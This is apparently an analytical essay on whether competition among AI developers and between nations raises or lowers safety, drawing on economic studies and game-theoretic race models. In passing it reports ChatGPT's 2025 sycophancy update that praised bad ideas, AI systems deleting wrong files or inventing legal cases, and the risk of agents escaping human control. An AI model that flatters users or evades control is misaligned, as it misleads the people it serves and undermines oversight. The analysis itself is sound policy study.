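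Critics reply that making developers safer does not ensure that all of them are safe. Meta did not publish a safety framework until February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. In Gan's scenario, racing labs complete the entire takeoff in 18 months, so a safeguard that spread this slowly would reach the last company when the danger was nearly over. Competition also may not explain why Meta acted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris a week after Meta's framework appeared. A published framework is also weak evidence of how strict a company's safeguards are.

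The effect of one laggard depends on how it responds when the other developers become safer. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a combined risk of 4.9 per cent. If four of them cut their risk to 0.1 per cent and the fifth changes nothing, the combined risk falls to 1.4 per cent, most of it from the fifth. If the fifth instead drops its precautions to attract impatient customers, and its risk rises to 5 per cent, the combined risk is 5.4 per cent, higher than before the others improved.

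Anthropic has not claimed that a race to the top is enough alone. Its critics conclude that governments also need to set a minimum standard. How far competition raises safety above that minimum depends on what customers reward, which economists have studied in several older markets.

### Software security

Customers want software companies to fix security flaws quickly, because each day without a fix, or patch, gives attackers another chance. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) tested whether competition makes companies patch faster. The same flaw often affects products from several companies, so they compared patching times between flaws that affected more companies and flaws that affected fewer.

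Competition could speed up patching in two ways. If the affected companies sell similar products, customers can see which companies are slow and punish them. Companies in different markets also put pressure on each other, because the first patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who has not yet fixed it. Arora and colleagues found evidence of both effects. An earlier version of the work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition for customers brought patches forward by 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by about 24. Companies with 10 per cent more sales of the affected product patched about 2.5 days sooner, as one would expect if they had more to lose.

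Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the opposite in the market for web browsers. The study covered 586 flaws that three vulnerability research programmes had reported to browser makers, which patched them between 2007 and 2016. With one fewer competitor, a company released its patch about five days earlier. This effect was smaller for a company that dominated the market.

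Jo explains this with a model in which companies compete for users through security alone. Let n be the number of companies, a the revenue from each user, φ the cost of security and B the fraction of users who never switch. Each company then chooses a security level of

s = √[(1 − B) · (n − 1)/n² · a/φ].

As with reputation, most of the security benefit of competition comes from the first rival. If (1 − B)a/φ is set to 1, a monopolist chooses a security level of 0, because security costs money and wins no new users. With two companies, each chooses 0.50. The level falls to 0.47 with three companies and 0.40 with five, because a company in a crowded market gains fewer users from the same improvement.

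The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measure different kinds of competition. Arora and colleagues looked at companies whose products shared a flaw, so customers could compare their responses directly, while Jo counted all the companies in a market, whether or not their products had the flaw. The browser result is also based on limited data. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and the number of competitors changed only gradually over the decade. Jo allowed for a general trend over time, but other changes at Microsoft could still account for some of the difference.

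Both studies measure how companies behave after releasing a product. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) also models the release itself. In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product customers value more releases it earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but invests more in patching them. Customers may well be better off, because they can use the software sooner and most bugs do little damage before the patch arrives. Releasing early and patching later works much less well when a flaw causes irreversible harm before anybody can fix it.

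### When customers want lower standards

Car owners in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested at a licensed private garage. The owner pays for the test and wants the car to pass, while the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly affects other people. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They have a strong motive to please owners, because an owner whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and repairs are worth far more to a garage than tests.

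Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage and the garage's local area. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed now passed. The pass rate kept rising until a garage had about six competitors.

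Several comparisons suggest that the cause was cheating to keep customers. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police and university garages, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Competition made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to competition about four times as strongly as the others.

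The rules of the test provided further evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several monitors, which aren't ready again until the car has been driven for some time. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two monitors not ready and newer cars with only one, so cheating was easier with the older cars. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

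Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 undeserved passes in four years, a modest total equal to about 2 per cent of all failures. They think the true number is higher because the first competitor has about three times the average effect. They also caution that the study cannot prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Still, the difference between the older and newer cars is hard to explain any other way, and it shows that a test that is harder to fake can remove most of the problem without reducing competition.

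Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and lose money if it is wrong. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the two older agencies responded.

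The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, for example from A− to A, for about one company in five, or one in nine when each company was compared with itself over time. Heavily indebted companies, which depend most on their ratings, benefited most. The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated as safe investments, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high.

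Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, so an agency that gives a generous rating pleases its customer immediately, while any damage to its reputation comes much later. This is the hidden-defect case in the table above, and falling profits make it worse.

Later research disputes part of this result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's expansion in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* After allowing for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. If they are right, ratings rose because of something else about the industries where Fitch grew. The finding on defaults is open to the same doubt because it uses the same measure of competition, but the evidence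 from emissions tests is stronger.

Investors do not always want accurate credit ratings, even though inaccurate ones can hurt them. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because investors who already own a bond do not want to see it downgraded. By contrast, Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2010 that competition had positive effects among analysts who recommend shares. Becker and Milbourn note that investors who use these recommendations pay for them indirectly and can soon check whether they were right.

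Carmakers show the same pattern as the garages. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, manufacturers missed emissions standards when meeting them would have cut too far into their profit margins or disappointed drivers who wanted power. However, Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct, even when customers would reward it, if firms respond to new competitors by specialising or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would have to carry it out.

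### The COVID-19 vaccine race

In 2020, drug companies raced to produce a COVID-19 vaccine. The prize was enormous, and President Trump suggested that one might be ready before the American election on 3 November. On 8 September, the heads of nine companies publicly pledged to apply for approval only after a large trial, designed to meet regulators' requirements, had shown their vaccine was safe and effective. The nine were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

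The leading companies kept to this. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people in their main trial and Moderna about 30,400. Both trials began on 27 July. In October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, asked companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose, which ruled out approval before the election. Pfizer applied on 20 November. Its trial had recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 among vaccine recipients and 162 among placebo recipients, an effectiveness of 95 per cent. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

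The companies saved time mainly in other ways. Governments had paid for factories and doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines would work, so production could start during the trials. AstraZeneca, one of the early leaders, paused its trials in September after a participant fell seriously ill. Its American trial stayed paused for more than six weeks, and the company never received authorisation in the United States.

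Careful testing was the fastest route to the prize because a company could not sell a vaccine without convincing trial results. Customers and courts contributed little to this caution, and American law shielded the companies from most lawsuits over the vaccines. The pledge probably changed little by itself because it mostly repeated what the FDA already required. It may have helped keep that requirement in place by making it harder for the White House to press any one company to apply early.

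A regulator's approval rule restrains only the companies that need its approval, and other governments set different rules. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 volunteers and before its main trial. That trial later reported an effectiveness of 91.6 per cent, so the gamble seems to have succeeded.

It also protects only against dangers that the required test can reveal. Johnson & Johnson gave its vaccine to about 22,000 people in its main trial. A side effect that strikes one person in a million would have about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a group that size. In April 2021, American regulators paused use of the vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous blood clot among nearly seven million people who had received it.

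### Which kinds of AI safety will customers pay for?

These cases suggest that competition improves quality when the people who pay for a product want that quality, can see it and are harmed when it is missing.

| Market | Who pays | Do they want the quality? | Can they see it? | Who suffers without it | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Users | Yes | Largely, in the time to a patch | Mostly users | Faster patches |
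| Web browsers | Search engines and advertisers | Only to attract users | Poorly | Users | Slower patches |
| Emissions tests | Car owners | No, they want a pass | Yes | The public | More undeserved passes |
| Credit ratings | The companies rated | No, they want a high rating | Only years later | Investors | Higher, less accurate ratings (disputed) |
| Vaccines | Governments | Yes | Through required trials | The people vaccinated | Fast development with full trials |

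Five markets are too few to prove a general rule, especially one drawn from those same markets, and the vaccine case shows that a regulator can supply part of what customers do not. But the rule gives a reasonable first guess about which aspects of safety AI companies will compete on.

Reliability in everyday use fits this view well. When an AI system deletes the wrong files or invents a legal case, the customer suffers the damage, notices it quickly and can switch to another developer. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to reduce such errors, and to do so faster when they have competitors.

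Flattery is a harder case, because users partly want it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it praised bad ideas. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that users in early tests had seemed to like the new version and that it had not specifically tested for flattery before the launch. Competition punishes obvious flattery, but it can reward a milder kind that keeps users happy, just as it can reward emissions testers who pass every car.

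Rare disasters meet no part of the condition. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the danger for $10 million would be worth far more to the world than it cost. If the system has 100 million users and the damage falls evenly on eight billion people, the users bear only 1.25 per cent of it. Together they would have reason to pay $1.25 million a year for the safeguard, or about one cent each. They also cannot practically check whether the danger is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, because in most years nothing happens either way.

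Customers may even prefer a system without the safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will sometimes refuse a biology student's legitimate question, and the student notices the refusal but not the disaster the filter might prevent. A competitor with a looser filter can then win customers the way a lenient garage does.

Some safety work can improve both kinds of safety. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, is more valuable to a business if it stays within its instructions, and the methods that keep it there may also make it less likely to escape human control. Large customers also worry about legal and political trouble from a supplier's mistakes. Where safety methods overlap, customers who pay for reliability also fund some protection against disasters, but only the part they need.

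More reliable products can also increase the total danger, because people trust them with more. If a system's serious errors fall from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000, but customers then give it ten times as many tasks, there are five times as many serious errors. Competition would have increased safety work and made each task safer, but the safety gap could still have widened. The studies of patches, emissions tests and ratings cannot settle this, because they measure the quality of a product or service, not how fast its dangers grow.

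## The view that a shared danger can hold rivals back

Although customers will pay little to prevent a disaster that mostly harms other people, a disaster could also destroy the company that caused it, along with its competitors. Some researchers think this gives rivals a selfish reason for restraint. They reject the common view that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing does not serve the racer's own interest, because it increases the danger to the racer and makes its opponents more likely to race too.

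If rivals share a danger, their contest may be a coordination game, in which each side wants to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that this is one possible outcome in a model of two states. In such a game, neither side has to act against its own interest to slow down, but each must be confident that the other will slow down too.

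### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when restraint is possible. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability, and development costs nothing. The safety gap opens when capability passes a safety threshold, which rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, at a hazard rate λ that either stays constant or rises with that firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms ignore any other harm it does, so they are cautious only to protect their own profits.

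Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to pause and wait for it.

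Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Let r be the yearly discount rate, and suppose the two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow by g(α − β) a year without danger. Measured in years of current profit, each firm is then worth

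1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow by α − β a year, but the firms collect them only until a disaster happens. A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so each firm is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Both firms therefore do better by pacing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

where the right-hand side is the profit growth that they give up by pacing.

Suppose α is 20 per cent, β is 10 per cent, r is 30 per cent and g is 0.5. (These are the numbers in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, divided by ten to give plausible yearly rates.) The cutoff is then 5 per cent a year. With a hazard of 9 per cent, each firm is worth 4.00 years of profit if both pace and 3.45 if both race, and the race ends in disaster after 11 years on average.

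This cutoff is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium. Below it, either firm could abandon pacing and earn at least as much as in a joint race, whatever its rival did. Above it, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff of (1 − g)α, which is the profit growth a leader gives up each year if it slows down alone (10 per cent in the example). If both firms slow down, each gets (1 − g)β of that back, because its rival takes less business from it.

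The table shows what each firm is worth, in years of its current profit, at three levels of hazard. In the fourth column, the leader stays on the threshold while a distant rival races.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing only |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing or pacing |
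| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

At 9 per cent, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if its rival is set on racing. At 12 per cent, a leader would rather stay on the threshold than race, even if its rival never slows down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

The higher cutoff depends on one firm being ahead. When two firms are level and one slows down, the other pushes the frontier forward just as fast, so the danger is unchanged. This helps explain the contrast with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the size of a catastrophe deters nobody. If the risk is the same whether a contestant deploys or waits, the loss cancels out of its decision. A shared danger restrains a firm only if the firm's own restraint reduces the danger, either because it is the leader or because its rival will respond.

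If fiercer competition raises β from 10 to 15 per cent, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, because firms gain less from racing when both do it. The higher cutoff stays at 10 per cent. Fiercer competition therefore widens the range in which an agreement would benefit both firms, but it gives neither firm more reason to slow down first.

Restraint is also easier to sustain if it begins before safety has fallen far behind. Once the firms are above the threshold, a pause stops their profits from growing, while the systems they have already built remain dangerous until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. If it will take longer, the firms race even under the pacing strategy.

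The threat of a race can keep firms pacing. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that pace as long as both have always done so, and race forever once either stops. If the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, this arrangement holds exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is credible because, at such hazard levels, racing is the best response to a rival that races.

However, cooperation between the firms is not always safe. If a firm's profits grow fast enough with its own capability (α greater than r + λ) and racing is still an equilibrium, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. They accept some danger in exchange for faster growth and ignore the losses to the public, which has no say in the decision.

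### Why faster safety progress does not end racing

When safety improves faster, firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent, so a hazard of 9 per cent is now enough to rule out racing. As g approaches 1, both cutoffs fall to zero.

That result assumes that a firm just past the threshold is in as much danger as one far beyond it. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms move away from the threshold by only 1 − g units a year. Up to a point, the smaller sacrifice still matters more, so faster progress favours pacing.

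With g at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing becomes possible when each unit of distance adds about 2.9 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and racing stops being an equilibrium at about 7.4 points. These cutoffs fall only to 2 and 4 points as g approaches 1, so if each unit adds 3 points, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

A lower discount rate also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. But when both strategies are possible, a firm cannot tell from either patience or faster safety work which one its rival will choose.

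### What rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival finds out, the rival can no longer catch up.

Pacing remains possible at longer lags when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 5.5 per cent, pacing fails if the lag is longer than about five months. The limit rises to two years at 7 per cent and six years at 9 per cent, and from 10 per cent upwards pacing is possible at any lag. Joint racing is also possible at every lag, so openness makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal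 their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, follow their research.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capability. Their teams choose precautions once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Here the firms keep making choices and can use information to respond to each other's speed. The lag model is also optimistic in assuming that hidden systems create no danger until the firm deploys them. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, secrecy would be more dangerous than these limits suggest.

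Even firms that can see each other may doubt each other's intentions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In this companion model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm notices immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race always ends by the point at which a firm would want to stop if its rival stopped too.

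Endless racing is possible if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, but in the paper's main example they have to be very slow. If racing leads to disaster after one year on average, firms race forever only if they would take more than 15 years on average to notice. Even then, they could instead coordinate on stopping.

Distrust is a more serious problem. Suppose some firms would never stop, and nobody knows which ones they are. In the same example, with an average detection time of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm sees less than a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 per cent, a firm can gain by stopping first, and two willing firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. At 50 per cent, the probability that they do so is at most 4.4 per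 cent.

These thresholds are low because racing in the example is close to suicidal. They do not mean that a little trust makes the world safe, because a firm that never stops will eventually cause the disaster by itself. If each of the two firms has a 50 per cent chance of being that kind, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

Faster detection can make stopping harder. If the average detection time falls from two years to 15 months, the minimum level of trust needed to stop rises from 9 to 11 per cent. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped loses less by racing until it has proof, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Very fast detection makes stopping easier again, because a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to follow almost immediately.

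### Waiting for the other firm to go first

Danger can also make firms hesitate to release a finished product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its system or tests it. A test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss a danger. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. A safe system earns a profit in both periods, while an unsafe one causes an accident, after which the firm pays damages and withdraws the system.

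The firms' risks are correlated because AI developers rely on similar models and methods, so an accident at one firm suggests that the other's system may also be unsafe. The first mover also has an advantage. If its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters, because it has collected data from users, who may also find it hard to switch.

Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. To see how the two can differ, suppose a safe system earns its suppliers $100 million per period, an accident costs $100 million, and firms that release together split both amounts equally. Suppose also that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The lower half of the table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods in two such cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

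| | Fear of missing out | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the systems are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a test detects an unsafe system | 100% | 75% |
| First mover's market share in the second period | 65% | 60% |
| Profit if both firms wait | $22.5 million | $6.9 million |
| Profit if it releases and its rival waits | $19.3 million | $4.0 million |
| Profit if it waits and its rival releases | $15.8 million | $16.0 million |
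| Profit if both release | $17.5 million | $10.0 million |

In the first case, a firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because it would earn $22.5 million by waiting and $19.3 million by releasing. If it expects its rival to release, it should also release, since it would lose market share by waiting and would bear only half the cost of any accident. Both firms may therefore release early only because each expects the other to, although both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that also links unsafe choices to fear of falling behind. If the first mover's share were 80 per cent instead of 65, releasing early would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

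In the second case, a firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the firm learns from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe, without risking an accident. Each firm therefore wants to free-ride by letting the other carry out the dangerous experiment. Both wait, so together they earn $13.8 million instead of the $20 million they would have earned if at least one had released early.

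As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from premature release to too little early release, and then disappears. Choi and colleagues calculate the boundaries for an accident that costs as much as one period's profit. With a first-mover share of 80 per cent, premature release can occur when the chance is between 50 and 62 per cent, and too little early release when it is between 62 and 73 per cent. Whether either problem occurs depends on the quality of the tests and how closely the firms' risks are correlated.

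When the danger is low, the possible loss is small compared with the value of a larger market share. As the danger grows, experimenting first becomes less attractive and learning from a rival more so. Above 73 per cent, neither firm would release early even if they made the decision together, so competition no longer distorts the decision. More expensive accidents would move these boundaries. If an accident cost nine times one period's profit, the range in which firms might want to delay would begin at 10 per cent instead of 50.

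Without a distortion, competing firms behave as cooperating firms would, but the public may still be unsafe. When an accident would do enormous harm to society and both periods count equally, the public is best off if neither firm releases early. Free-riding that keeps both firms waiting then lowers their profit but protects everyone else. Premature release harms both the firms and the public, and Choi and colleagues find that it becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' systems become more similar.

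### When the argument breaks down

Both models take the pace of safety work as given. If researchers can learn how to control advanced systems only by studying them, a pause would also slow the rise of the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and safety would take longer to catch up. If the firms had to pay for the research themselves, each would be tempted to leave it to the other, because a higher threshold protects both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge leaving out investment in safety. The two models can therefore show how rivals might keep the safety gap small by waiting, but not whether rivalry raises the safety level or the safety share.

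Pacing also works because the danger disappears when safety catches up. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that remains after development stops. A firm then weighs the profit from continuing against only the danger that continuing would add, since it cannot escape the danger that already exists. A danger that is severe but no longer rising therefore cannot stop the race. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because firms that expect to be destroyed soon have less to protect.

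The free-riding result depends on rivals being able to survive an accident. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, and its competitor stays in business and learns from the mistake. This describes serious software failures and self-driving car crashes reasonably well. But if a disaster ruined every firm, none would be left to use the lesson, so waiting for a rival to experiment would offer no protection.

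Finally, rivals have to see roughly the same danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In the pacing example, suppose the true hazard is 9 per cent but one firm believes it is 4 per cent. That firm values a joint race at 4.17 years of profit and pacing at 4.00, so it will race even if its rival would pace forever. If each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five.

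## The view that great-power AI rivalry is beneficial

In the models of shared danger, both rivals fear the same disaster. Many people who want the United States to race for AI fear that disaster less than they fear China finishing first and dominating other countries. Others welcome the rivalry for reasons such as lower prices or the hope that two strong states will keep each other in check. These reasons amount to five separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

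| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The race will happen anyway, so winning is better than losing | The rival will race whatever we do, and its victory would be worse than the dangers of racing |
| Racing builds a lead that the leader can later spend on safety | Racing lengthens the lead, and the leader then slows down |
| Rivalry brings money and urgency to safety | States need AI they can control, and safety work keeps up with capability |
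| Two powers are safer than one that dominates | Each power restrains the other, and the balance is stable |
| Competition spreads cheaper and better AI | Rivalry between states, and not only between companies, lowers prices |

The economics of races can test the claims about a lead and about money for safety, because both concern how contestants use time and effort. Ordinary market economics can test the claim about prices. No model of a race can settle whether a Chinese victory would be worse than a disaster, or whether a balance of power is better than American dominance, because those are questions of politics and values.

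### Winning is better than losing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has the heading "Winning the Race", argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

The economist Tyler Cowen regards contests like the AI race as a permanent feature of modern history. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of one of his columns, he argues that space weapons, hypersonic missiles and lasers would have posed comparable threats even without AI. He wants the United States to keep its lead and to leave development to private companies, which built the strongest models. He also sees a cultural benefit, and told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI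 With a Western Soul*, that if everyone uses AI with a Western outlook, this is arguably the biggest "soft power win in all of human history".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most detailed version of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to pack decades of military progress into a few years. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let the leading country disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He also argues that a dictator with robotic police that always obey would have little to fear from coups or uprisings, and could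 stay in power indefinitely.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reduces this case to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or soon will be.

If all four are true, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both sides race, because a race makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because dominance may require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

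In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' premises but derive different payoffs from them. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat every other state, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that powerful would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and it would have to improve very quickly to give a decisive lead, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it could also dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating.

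The table gives the value of each outcome to one state and how sure that state must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is a better choice than racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their numbers to matter.

| | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
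| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | No confidence is enough | Even certainty gives only a tie | More than 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from their payoffs that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But under those payoffs, racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better by racing. Their case therefore depends on the further argument that restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely and that states can verify and enforce agreements.

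States need much less trust under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, but a state that fears extinction might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

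It is harder to judge whether the race will happen anyway. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many leading models openly. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and the other between the superpowers. These views differ partly because competing to build better AI is not the same as a national effort to reach AGI first.

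Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership did not yet appreciate the importance of AGI, and he expected rapid American progress to change that. If he was right, American racing would help cause the Chinese effort that is supposed to justify the racing.

### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He thinks developers may have to pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment, or move a large part of their computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead can use up some of it this way, but one with a two-month lead would probably press on for fear of what its rival might do.

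Race theory supports part of this argument. In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model, the leader slows down once its rival is two steps behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But neither result shows that racing lengthens the lead.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, and that racing doubles a country's speed. At their normal pace, the United States would reach that level in 10 years and China in 12.

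| | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| Only the United States races | 5 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Both race | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| Only the United States races, but China steals its work | 5 years | 5 years 2 months | 2 months |

If only the United States races, it gains five more years to study dangerous systems before China has any, which is valuable if safety research needs such systems. Racing does not delay China's arrival, however. If China responds by doubling its speed too, the American lead is half as long as it would be without a race, and the first dangerous AI still arrives after five years instead of ten.

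Theft would shrink the lead even more, so Aschenbrenner insists that American labs improve their security. Measures that slow China, such as security and limits on chip exports, lengthen the lead without rushing American development.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the follower's enmity also limits how careful the leader can be. When American writers promise "complete dominance" over rivals, they give China a reason to take bigger risks to overtake the United States.

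Aschenbrenner's plan for ending the race could ease this problem. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it offer to leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of weapons. The deal would make losing less frightening for China, but only if China trusted the United States to keep a promise it could break without consequences.

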